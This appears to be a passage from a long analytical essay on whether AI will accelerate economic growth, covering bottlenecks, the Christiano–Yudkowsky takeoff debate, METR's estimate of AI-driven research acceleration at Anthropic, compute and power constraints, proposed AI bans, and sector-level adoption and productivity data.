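The elasticity of substitution between consumer goods could be higher than the elasticity between the tasks needed to make one of them. A car can't be built without all its parts, but a household can change what it buys. If AI makes entertainment or medical advice very cheap, people might buy far more of it and spend less on restaurants or larger homes.

Total growth could depend heavily on how easily one group of goods can replace another. Suppose the goods that make up half of all spending become 100 times as abundant, while the output of everything else stays the same. If the elasticity of substitution between the two groups is one half, total output about doubles. If it is two, output rises 30-fold, because people more readily replace the expensive goods with the cheap ones.

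The evidence so far suggests the lower elasticity, at least for broad categories. Spending on health and education has grown even as those services became relatively more expensive, and computers take a smaller share of business income than they did in 2000. Dourado is indifferent to another millionfold increase in media. That is one person's opinion, but many people who have more films available than they could watch probably share it.

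Moll and Imas list five conditions that must all hold for double-digit growth, one of which is that spending on automated goods stays high. They expect people to keep paying for goods and services that AI cannot fully produce, including those where buyers want human contact. This condition matters because statisticians weight each good by roughly what people currently spend on it when they measure growth. If purchases of fast-improving goods rise by 50% a year and everything else by 1%, total growth reaches 10% only if the fast-improving goods make up about 18% of spending. Those goods must also keep that share while their prices fall by a third each year.

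New goods could keep the fast sectors' share of the economy high. Few people want a thousand times as many films, but many would pay a great deal for a treatment for dementia, which no quantity of existing goods can replace. Jones and Tonetti use a fixed list of tasks and count a new invention as a better way of doing an old one. They also tried a version with entirely new goods, which they say was much more complicated but led to many of the same predictions. Whether new goods would avoid the weak links depends on how people make and deliver them. Even if AI designed a dementia treatment in a day, patients would still have to wait for the clinical trial.

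## Can slow sectors delay the development of AI itself?

Clinical trials can delay a drug that AI designed, but not the development of the next AI model. AI researchers mostly write code, run it and look at the results, so many of their test cycles are short. Training a large model takes longer, but far less time than building a reactor. Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and American law did not require it to get prior approval for any of them.

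AI research also differs from other fast fields because its product can do some of the research. Suppose the first doubling of AI's capability takes *T* months, and each later doubling takes *r* times as long as the one before. If *r* is below one, the doublings come faster and faster, and infinitely many of them fit into

*T* / (1 − *r*)

months. With a first doubling of 12 months and an *r* of 0.5, that is 24 months. With an *r* of 0.9 it is ten years, and if *r* is above one, progress slows down. Better AI lowers *r* by speeding up research. Ideas that get harder to find raise it, and so does any input that companies can't obtain faster by being cleverer, such as a grid connection. No real process has infinitely many doublings, so some limit must eventually take over.

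If *r* stayed well below one for even a year or two, AI could become extremely capable before the effect was visible in GDP. The feedback happens inside a few companies, so weak links elsewhere in the economy could keep total output growing slowly without interrupting the feedback.

### Will world output double first?

In a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with the usual 3% or so. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one, and companies will have strong reasons to use it. AI would then visibly transform the economy years before the most extreme changes.

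Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about this prediction in an online chat. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, expected growth to stay close to normal until an AI appeared that could kill everyone. Much of his argument was about regulation. Governments already forbid some of the changes that would raise output most, such as building more houses and letting workers cross borders. "Oh, that's illegal? Well, so will be AIs building houses!" he wrote. He also argued that designing vaccines faster would not help much, because the design already took about a day and the rest of the wait was for permission to sell them. He imagined a company whose technology could produce a true self-driving car, but the same technology would end the world a few years before regulators would have approved the car.

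Christiano replied that AI could help people make things such as factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment. He accepted that some places would refuse to build them, but called such refusal "kind of improbable as a prediction for the whole world". Yudkowsky answered that rich countries all reject open borders, and that their regulators make the same mistakes "with an almost perfect precision".

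Each of them has the better argument for some goods. One permissive country can make solar panels for everyone else, so bans elsewhere would not stop world output from rising. But people need houses and hospital care where they live. Since these local goods make up a large share of spending, Christiano's four-year doubling would need either looser rules in many countries or a very large increase in the output of everything else.

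Yudkowsky had another reason besides regulation. He expected AI's abilities to jump, and compared this to a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron releases an average of 0.999 new ones, a single neutron leads to about 1,000 in total and the reaction dies out. At an average of 1.001, the reaction can grow without limit. By this analogy, a tiny improvement in design can make an enormous difference to the result.

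Christiano thought AI would speed up AI research gradually, and he wanted to measure the speed of the whole process, including its bottlenecks. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if a human gatekeeper ended up setting the pace, so that overall progress never doubled. Christiano said in that case he would have been wrong.

World output has grown at roughly 3% a year since 2021. That fits Yudkowsky's forecast, but Christiano did not expect a boom this early either. Christiano was right that coding assistants would improve gradually until they made programmers much faster, and that investment in AI would rise enormously. Yudkowsky doubted that AI could attract so much investment unless it earned large profits that regulators could not block, but he named coding as a lightly regulated field where income might jump.

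Christiano now worries about much shorter timescales. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes him as seeing a "reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people, or of someone overthrowing the government. He sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. At 3% a year, the world economy grows by only 13% in four years. If AI became that dangerous by mid-2027, it would have done so without the economic boom Christiano had expected to come first.

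### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing staff and examining internal data. They estimate that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

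METR measured this with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure for all developers' models together is 1.4. The gap between 1.9 and 1.4 could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

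METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Since 80% of an extra 0.9 is about 0.7, AI alone would have sped up progress to roughly 1.7 times its earlier rate. Anthropic employees with access to the company's most capable internal model reported a much larger gain, saying they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

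The employees could be right without contradiction, because a company also needs computing time for experiments and good judgement about which ones to run. Kwa makes a similar argument in writing about Anthropic's output of code, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions. If a researcher spends half their time on work other than coding, then by Amdahl's law even instant coding can at most double their output, until AI can do the other half too.

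METR reported no significant bottlenecks that would prevent further acceleration. This is the most important claim for whether slow inputs can delay AI, but outsiders can't check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the analysis of bottlenecks was among the missing parts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreements within METR's team.

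The report had a large effect on forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather keep its AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

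Their methods give a range of dates for the superhuman researcher. Extrapolating employees' self-reported productivity gives mid-2028, while their main model, restricted to simulations that match METR's figure, gives a median of February 2027. Several of the methods rely on the same METR report, so their agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it looks. The group's forecasts have also changed a lot. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns* reports that in December 2025 the group had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034. As recently as August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's timelines had hardly changed. They are right to update on new evidence, but a forecast that can shift by years within three months should have wide error bars.

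Ege Erdil, one of the reviewers of explosive growth, still expects a longer wait for superhuman AI than Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. That is a harder milestone than superhuman research, so their views are closer than the dates 2027 and 2040 suggest. They agree that society needs a plan in either case.

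Other sceptics look at how AI performs inside companies. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with checkable answers. The length of task that AI completes 80% of the time on OpenAI's own work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend or the AI Futures Project's original scenario would predict. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises Naam's further argument that, because of diminishing returns, each improvement will need exponentially more computing power and money. If so, *r* would rise towards one, and the physical inputs would start to matter a great deal.

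### Chips, power and permits

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Compute could still have mattered, since its supply kept growing at the same pace. AI companies need a steady flow of new chips, buildings to house them, and electricity to run them.

Chip factories take years to build. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, began construction in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, complained that every step needed a permit and that approvals took at least twice as long as in Taiwan. Finished processors must then be joined to fast memory, a step called advanced packaging that few factories can do. Power equipment is scarce too. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimated in 2025 that American buyers waited an average of 128 weeks for a large transformer.

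The International Energy Agency's 2026 outlook projects that data centres will use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. They used about 485 in 2025, according to Enlit World. AI facilities account for roughly three quarters of the increase, or 386 terawatt-hours, equivalent to a constant load of about 44 gigawatts. The agency expects delayed grid connections and shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment to limit growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can now support, and developers will not build all of them.

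Local rules have already stopped or delayed many data centres. Singapore halted new ones from 2019 to 2022. Ireland's grid operator stopped accepting new ones around Dublin in the early 2020s, and the country's regulator now requires new data centres to provide generation or storage to match their demand. In Northern Virginia, the utility Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that large data centres might wait up to seven years for a connection. In 2025, a judge there voided the rezoning for one of the world's largest planned data-centre sites because the county had not given residents proper notice. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents had blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025.

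Developers often find a way around such obstacles. When Singapore stopped new projects, many companies built across the border in Malaysia. Elon Musk's company xAI says it set up its first Memphis supercomputer in an empty factory in 122 days. It ran gas turbines on site because the grid could not supply enough power. Environmental lawyers counted 35 turbines there before the county had issued an air permit, and in July 2025 the county allowed 15. On-site power saves time, but makers of large gas turbines also have backlogs of several years.

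A data centre can go almost anywhere with power and a good network connection, whereas a home has to be near its owner's job. Strict rules in one county therefore delay AI much less than they delay housing.

The total delay depends on how many projects are late. If AI computing capacity would otherwise double every year, and a share *f* of new capacity arrives *D* years late, the industry reaches any given total late by

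−log₂(1 − *f* + *f* × 2^(−*D*)) years.

If a third of new capacity arrives three years late, total capacity falls only six months behind schedule, or about 15 months if two thirds is late. Even cancelling a third of all projects would delay it by only seven months, because the remaining two thirds would keep doubling.

A shortage that slows growth everywhere would do more harm. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. The International Energy Agency's projection implies slower growth. If AI facilities used 100 terawatt-hours in 2025, a round guess, adding the projected 386 by 2030 would increase their electricity use by 37% a year. Chips do about 40% more computing per unit of electricity each year, so computing capacity would grow about 1.9-fold a year.

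| Increase in computing capacity | Time at 3.3-fold growth a year | Time at 1.9-fold growth a year | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 0.9 years | 1.7 years | 0.8 years |
| 10 times | 1.9 years | 3.6 years | 1.7 years |
| 100 times | 3.9 years | 7.2 years | 3.3 years |

These are delays in computing capacity, so the delay to AI itself would probably be shorter. Better algorithms let companies do more with the same chips, and scarce chips give them more reason to look for such algorithms. Some of the slowdown would happen under any rules, because factories can't expand 3.3-fold a year forever. A reasonable estimate is that physical inputs could delay AI by a few months to about three years, and that permits would cause only part of that delay.

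The delay also depends on whose forecast is right. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, it will mostly run on chips and power that companies already have or are now installing, so a grid shortage in 2029 would come too late to prevent it. Erdil's longer timeline leaves more time both for shortages to slow AI down and for utilities and chip makers to catch up.

### Could law make AI a slow domain?

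A ban could delay AI far longer than a shortage of electrical transformers. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objects in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) that the bill would cover existing systems. In November, Casar said it was a priority for the next Congress to pass a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI).

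The narrower ban would target the feedback in AI research, but it would be hard to define. METR found that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from human researchers using AI as an assistant. Allowing that use could let much of the acceleration continue, but banning it might forbid ordinary coding tools. Large training runs would be easier to police because they need huge numbers of chips from a few manufacturers.

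Neither ban has become law, and President Trump has opposed slowing down. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in September, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but Trump and Nvidia's Jensen Huang did not. Passing a ban into law before 2029 would therefore probably require Trump to change his mind or two thirds of both houses of Congress to override his veto. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, Shapira lists an article reporting that China also rejected Amodei's call. An American ban without China would slow the leading companies, but other developers could continue.

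The EU recently postponed part of its broad AI law, the AI Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the duties on high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. These duties mainly affect how companies sell and use AI, and the Act largely exempts research done before a product reaches the market. Postponing them may therefore speed up adoption in Europe, but it should have little effect on how fast AI improves. Developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties to assess and reduce serious risks, but they don't need a regulator's approval to start training.

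The delay shows that lawmakers can loosen rules before they take effect, but the same amendment banned AI "nudification" apps from December 2026. AI law could become stricter about particular harms while leaving research alone, just as drug law mostly leaves laboratory work alone.

For now, the closest thing to prior approval for frontier AI is a company's own safety policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A developer that sets its own threshold and judges whether its models have crossed it can choose whether to slow down.

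A temporary legal barrier could also make later progress more sudden. Christiano said in 2021 that a very fast takeoff was likely if something unrelated to AI's abilities kept people from using it to speed up AI research, and then one day they became willing to use it. The size of the jump would depend on what the law had allowed in the meantime. If a two-year pause stopped new training runs but computing capacity kept growing 1.9-fold a year, companies would restart with about 3.6 times their earlier capacity. In March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez were proposing a moratorium on new data centres (Shapira discusses it in *Liron’s 700% Productivity Increase, Bernie & AOC’s Datacenter Ban*). A moratorium like this would limit that build-up, but would do little to slow research on the computers that companies already own.

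## Where have AI's effects arrived first?

Dourado's argument implies that AI should change digital and lightly regulated fields such as software and media first, and health care, energy and construction last. American surveys and industry statistics now allow a rough test of this, but the result depends on whether "effects" means adoption, productivity or what AI can do.

### Which businesses use AI

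Every two weeks the US Census Bureau sends a survey to 200,000 businesses, and about 20,000 answer. One question is whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The early 2025 figures in the table come from *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in the Health Care Sector* (Nguyen, Whaley and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 figures come from the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and, for health care, from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a tabulation of the bureau's data by the consultancy Kent Applied.

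| Sector | Old question, early 2025 | New question, survey closing 3 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 23.2% | 39.7% |
| Finance and insurance | 11.6% | 33.9% |
| Health care and social assistance | 8.3% | 21.9% |
| All firms | about 9% (mid-2025) | 19.8% |

The information sector, which includes software, publishing and broadcasting, is well ahead in using AI. Mining, construction, hotels and restaurants use it least, according to Syverson (2026), a productivity economist at the University of Chicago. The prediction fits these sectors but not finance or retail. Finance is one of the most heavily regulated industries in the country and also one of the heaviest users of AI. Retailers need few permissions to change how they work, yet only about 14% of them used it.

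The kind of work people do explains this order better than regulation does. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) suggests that businesses use AI most for cognitive and analytical work. Bank staff and programmers spend their days working with text and numbers at a computer, while shop assistants mostly don't.

The two columns of the table are not comparable because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", and now asks about "any of its business functions". A clinic that used AI only to schedule appointments could reasonably have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one. Allen reports that measured adoption jumped by 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing when the question changed, so part of the apparent boom among manufacturers comes from AI use in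 office work that the old question missed.

Following an executive order, the bureau changed the wording again in October 2026, to "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The change seems to have had little effect on the national figure, which was 24.6% in the last survey before it and 24.2% and 25.0% in the next two.

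*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that 57% of these used it in no more than three business functions. Sales and marketing was the most common, followed by strategy and IT. Two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks, not to take over any task completely, and only 2% of firms had cut jobs because of it.

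Other surveys give much higher figures because they count workers instead of firms. More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, and each counts as much in the 18% as a company with 100,000. Weighting firms by employment raises the figure to 32%. The FRED Blog reports that 39.2% of workers surveyed said they had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024.

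### Is health care an exception?

In the survey covering 21 September to 4 October 2026, 27.6% of health care and social assistance firms said they used AI, compared with 24.6% of all firms. If regulation decided the order in which sectors adopt AI, health care should be one of the last, because the law reserves much of the work for licensed people, strict privacy rules cover patients' records, and many medical AI products need the FDA's permission.

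The three-point gap was probably unusually large by chance. Kent Applied calculates that health care's lead averaged 1.8 points over the twelve weeks to early October, and in the two surveys after the latest change of wording it was 0.4 and 0.3 points. But health care was ahead of the national figure in all 26 surveys from November 2025 to the start of November 2026, so the lead is unlikely to be noise. Health care is an ordinary adopter, a little above average and far behind finance, but still well ahead of what the prediction implies.

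Under the old question, Nguyen and colleagues found health care well behind finance, education, professional services and information in AI use, though it was probably close to the national average. The sector also excludes some of the most likely AI users, since the statistics classify drug companies as manufacturers and many life-science laboratories as professional services.

Health workers, however, report using AI less than other workers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Health Care Workers Report Lower Workplace AI Use Than Peers* (2026) describes a Census Bureau household survey from March 2026, in which about a third of health workers said they had used AI at work in the previous week, compared with 41% of other workers. After adjusting for age, education, income and type of employment, the gap was 12.2 percentage points. Health workers used AI less even for administration (17.4% against 29.9%).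 They used it more only for "medical care", which the questionnaire did not define. Only about a tenth of the people contacted responded, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

Both surveys could be right. If one person in a ten-person clinic uses AI to prepare bills, the business survey counts the clinic as a user, but the household survey counts only one of its ten workers. Health care also employs many nurses and aides whose work is mostly physical. Nursing and residential homes use AI at about half the rate of doctors' offices and other outpatient services.

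Hospitals use generative AI much more than the sector as a whole. In a 2025 survey of 2,203 US hospitals, 77% used it, up from 32% a year earlier (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026, *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*). The table shows some of the tasks they use it for.

| Task | Share of hospitals using AI for it |
|---|---|
| Writing notes from recordings of visits | 73% |
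| Predicting which inpatients are at risk | 70% |
| Helping to interpret medical images | 55% |
| Billing | 53% |
| Scheduling | 53% |
| Suggesting billing codes | 45% |
| Recommending treatments | 41% |
| Requesting insurers' authorisation for treatment | 30% |

The survey counts a hospital if it uses AI for a task at all, so the 73% in the first row is not the share of notes that AI writes. Still, hospitals clearly use AI for more than paperwork. Regulation and professional custom seem to control who makes the decision. AI drafts a note or flags a suspicious scan, and a clinician checks it and remains responsible. The survey's 16 uses include neither diagnosing a patient without a clinician nor prescribing a drug.

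Some of the paperwork gains also do little for the economy. Becker's Hospital Review's *27% of health systems pay for commercial AI licenses* reports that about 1,000 hospitals use a tool that drafts appeals when an insurer refuses to pay. Mount Sinai in New York overturned 3% more refusals with similar tools, which brought in an estimated $12 million a year. That money comes from insurers, who can buy AI to write better refusals. Patients receive more care only if the staff who used to write appeals move to more useful work.

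### Which industries have become more productive?

Output per hour in the United States grew by about 1.5% a year in the 2010s and has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, according to Syverson. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and most firms adopted similar tools much later, so AI can't have started this acceleration, though it may be contributing now. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on total productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

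The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that total factor productivity grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026, after adjusting for how intensively firms used their workers and equipment. Output per hour can rise without such growth if firms buy more equipment for each worker, and they have been buying a lot for data centres. Mint's *The AI productivity boom is not here (yet)* (2026) notes that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where output per worker is low, and this raises the average without making anyone more productive. One year of total factor productivity data is noisy, but it shows no sign of a boom.

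National totals could hide gains in a few industries, so economists have looked for a pattern across industries. In the best-known analysis, St. Louis Fed researchers asked workers how much time AI saved them, then compared the answers with each industry's productivity growth since ChatGPT, relative to its pre-pandemic trend, according to Keynes's *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data*. Productivity growth tended to rise more in industries where workers saved more time. The correlation was 0.32, and each extra percentage point of time saved was associated with 2.7 points of extra productivity growth, according to SmartBrief's *AI's productivity is finally hitting the real economy*.

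That second number is too large to be the effect of the time saved. If AI saves workers 1% of their hours and they spend all that time producing more, output per hour rises by about 1%. Either workers underestimate how much AI helps, or most of the extra growth in those industries has another cause. A correlation of 0.32 also leaves about 90% of the variation between industries unexplained.

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) found a similar, equally fragile pattern in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter*. Industries with more AI users had faster productivity growth, and adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in growth across industries. But it accounted for less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry contributed to the national pickup. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information sector's, although manufacturers use AI less.

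Syverson compared sectors in the same way and could not rule out that the correlation between AI use and accelerating productivity was due to chance. Retail is the main reason, because its productivity accelerated sharply even though few retailers use AI. Leaving retail out more than doubles the correlation, but he admits there is little statistical excuse for doing so. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA’s Industry Economic Accounts*, from the agency that calculates American GDP, finds in its main model that AI raises productivity, but the results are weaker under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. Keynes reports that the consultant Tera Allas found no sign in British data that industries using AI were growing unusually fast.

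In a note of 6 November 2026, the bank Morgan Stanley divided the economy into 64 industries and classed 12 of them as highly exposed to AI. Eastmoney's *海外研选日报1109* (2026), a Chinese digest of bank research, summarises the note.

| Contribution to growth in output per employee | Year to mid-2025 | Year to mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 industries highly exposed to AI | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |
| All other industries | 1.0 points | 0.4 points |
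| Total | 2.4% | 2.4% |

The dozen industries supplied 83% of the growth. Output per employee rose by 6.8% in those industries and 0.8% in industries with medium exposure, and fell by 0.7% in industries with low exposure. Total growth was the same in both years, because the exposed industries sped up and everything else slowed down by the same amount. So although the pattern appears to match the prediction, the share for AI-heavy industries can rise without any acceleration in total growth.

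Morgan Stanley also attributes the growth mainly to investment in AI infrastructure, rather than to businesses reorganising their work around AI. A company that rents out computing power records higher productivity when demand rises, whether or not its customers get anything useful done. The figures are therefore a better measure of spending on AI than of what AI does for its users.

Results within the dozen vary a lot. Data processing and software firms are producing much more with fewer employees, as we would expect from automation. Law firms are hiring while their output stagnates, and computer makers are hiring faster while their output falls. Lenders are cutting staff, but the cause is uncertain. According to Sina's summary of the same note, the bank considers AI a likely cause, while Eastmoney's summary mentions the weak housing market as another possibility.

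### Why the industry figures can't settle the question

Fast growth may lead to AI adoption, rather than the reverse. Innovative, fast-growing industries tend to try new tools early, so they would have both high adoption and high productivity growth even if the tools were useless. Comparing each industry with its own earlier trend, as the St. Louis Fed did, removes some of this bias. But the bias remains if an industry's growth sped up after 2022 for some other reason and its firms then had more money to spend on AI.

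Experiments inside companies give better evidence. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a company that gave its customer-support staff an AI assistant at different times, and compared staff who had it with those still waiting. Those with the assistant resolved about 15% more problems per hour. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’*, reports that Goldman Sachs found gains of around 30% in two specific uses, but no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity across the economy. The weak-link models of Jones and Tonetti predict large gains on a few tasks and small gains overall, although low adoption would produce the same result.

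The statistics could also be missing real gains. Syverson describes a "productivity J-curve", in which measured productivity dips when firms adopt a major new technology and overshoots later. Suppose a company has 100 employees who make 100 units a day, and it assigns ten of them to redesign the work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, and measured productivity drops by 10% because statisticians don't count the redesign as output. If the redesign later lets all 100 employees make 120 units, measured productivity rises by a third from its low point, although it is only 20% higher than before the redesign began.

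Syverson's research with Brynjolfsson and Rock found that productivity can be understated for more than a decade. That makes the theory hard to refute, because productivity would look flat whether firms were preparing for large gains or AI wasn't helping them much. Executives believe the gains are coming. The St. Louis Fed found that about 95% of the sentences about AI and productivity in American companies' earnings calls described gains that were still in the future.

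### Software, mathematics and storms

AI's abilities have advanced furthest in fields where answers are quick to check. Software is the obvious example. Its test cycles are short, and METR has measured rapid growth in the length of the tasks AI can complete.

Mathematics has moved even faster. Carollo and colleagues cite the resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous claim about the shortest paths between corners of high-dimensional shapes. Huiberts (2026) reports in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that the proof passed Lean, a program that checks every logical step. Nobody has to trust the AI, or even understand the proof, to know that it is correct. Understanding is much harder to check,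 but Tao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that it was the goal, and that solved problems are only a proxy for it.

AI is already used in hurricane forecasting, where mistakes can kill people. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that up to 6 September, Google DeepMind's model had predicted the paths of the 2026 season's storms better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts, by as much as 30% five days ahead. It predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts did. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), the centre has used AI models only since June 2025 and already ranks DeepMind's among its best tools.

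An AI weather model can be trained without waiting days to check each forecast. Meteorologists have decades of detailed records, so the model can make millions of forecasts of past weather and compare each one with what happened. Drug researchers have no such record for the candidates they rejected. Forecasters could also adopt AI safely without a formal approval process, because they ran the new model beside the old ones, saw which did better, and continued to issue the official warnings themselves.

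### Does checkability predict the order better than regulation?

Both explanations predict early effects in software and mathematics, which are easy to check and lightly regulated, and later effects in new medicines, which are slow to check and heavily regulated. Telling the explanations apart requires fields where their predictions differ.

| Field | Time needed to check an answer | Permission needed before use | AI by late 2026 |
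|---|---|---|---|
| Software | minutes | rarely | completes tasks that take a skilled person a day or more |
| Reading medical images | minutes for a second reader, days or weeks for a biopsy | usually | assists in 55% of hospitals (2025) |
| Business strategy | years, if ever | no | 45% of firms that use AI use it here, with no clear evidence of better decisions |
| New medicines | years | yes | no approved drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule |

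Medical imaging and business strategy both suggest that AI is more likely to do a task well if the results can be checked. Software that reads scans usually needs the FDA's permission, but it has spread widely because hospitals have huge archives of scans with known diagnoses. Nobody needs permission to use AI to plan a company's strategy, but few people would say that it has overtaken good managers at this, and it would be hard to prove if it had.

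However, checkability predicts adoption poorly. Strategy is the second most common business use of AI in the Census Bureau's working paper, ahead of IT. People seem willing to use AI where nobody can tell whether it helps, perhaps because a plausible plan is useful as a first draft and takes almost no time or money to produce.

Robotics doesn't fit the theory that AI improves fastest where results are easy to check. Anyone can see at once whether a robot has folded a shirt, yet robots have improved much more slowly than programs that write code. Progress also depends on how much time and money each attempt takes. A robot needs seconds or minutes for every try, wears out, and behaves differently in a simulation than in a real kitchen, while a computer can attempt thousands of programming problems at once.

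AI's early success in software has other possible explanations. Models can learn from the large amount of free code on the internet, and AI companies employ thousands of programmers whose work they would like to speed up. METR also reports that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score, so AI may reach fields where work can be checked quickly only a few years before it reaches the others.

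Regulated fields also tend to be those where results are slow to check, because legislatures require prior approval mostly where harm can stay hidden for years, as with drugs and reactors. If AI arrives late in those fields, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from the law. Current evidence suggests that quick, cheap tests best predict where AI becomes capable, while working on a computer best predicts who adopts it. Regulation most clearly affects whether AI may act alone.

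### Slok's forecast of long delays

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, sees no sign yet that AI is raising profit margins outside the technology industry, according to The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond"...* He argues that privacy rules and the need to overhaul processes could delay productivity gains in health care, banking, energy, pharmaceuticals and manufacturing far longer than investors assume. If the gains take five years instead of five months, he warns, many AI stocks will fall sharply.

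Slok's forecast is about productivity and profits, so high adoption in banks and hospitals does not contradict it. A bank can give every employee an AI assistant and still wait years for its compliance department to approve a new way of making loans. The official figures so far fit his forecast, but they would look much the same if AI were slow to raise productivity and profits everywhere.

Executives' own estimates suggest otherwise. FinanzNachrichten's *Neue Studie von Morgan Stanley zu KI-Produktivitätsgewinnern* (2026) reports on another Morgan Stanley study, in which health care companies reported the largest productivity gain from AI, at 12.3%, compared with 10.4% for software companies and 10.0% for banks. If these estimates were accurate, Slok would already be wrong about two of his five industries.

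The bank's figures are open to doubt. Business Today's *AI could deliver double digit productivity gains* reports that the bank interviewed health care executives in October 2025 and those in software and banking in April 2026, so the ranking compares different periods. All ten industry groups reported gains between 8.2% and 12.3% over the previous twelve months. The survey suggests that AI helped property companies slightly more than software companies, which is hard to believe, and a narrow range around 10% looks more like a popular guess than a set of measurements. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also found in a survey of American executives that measured gains lag behind perceived gains.

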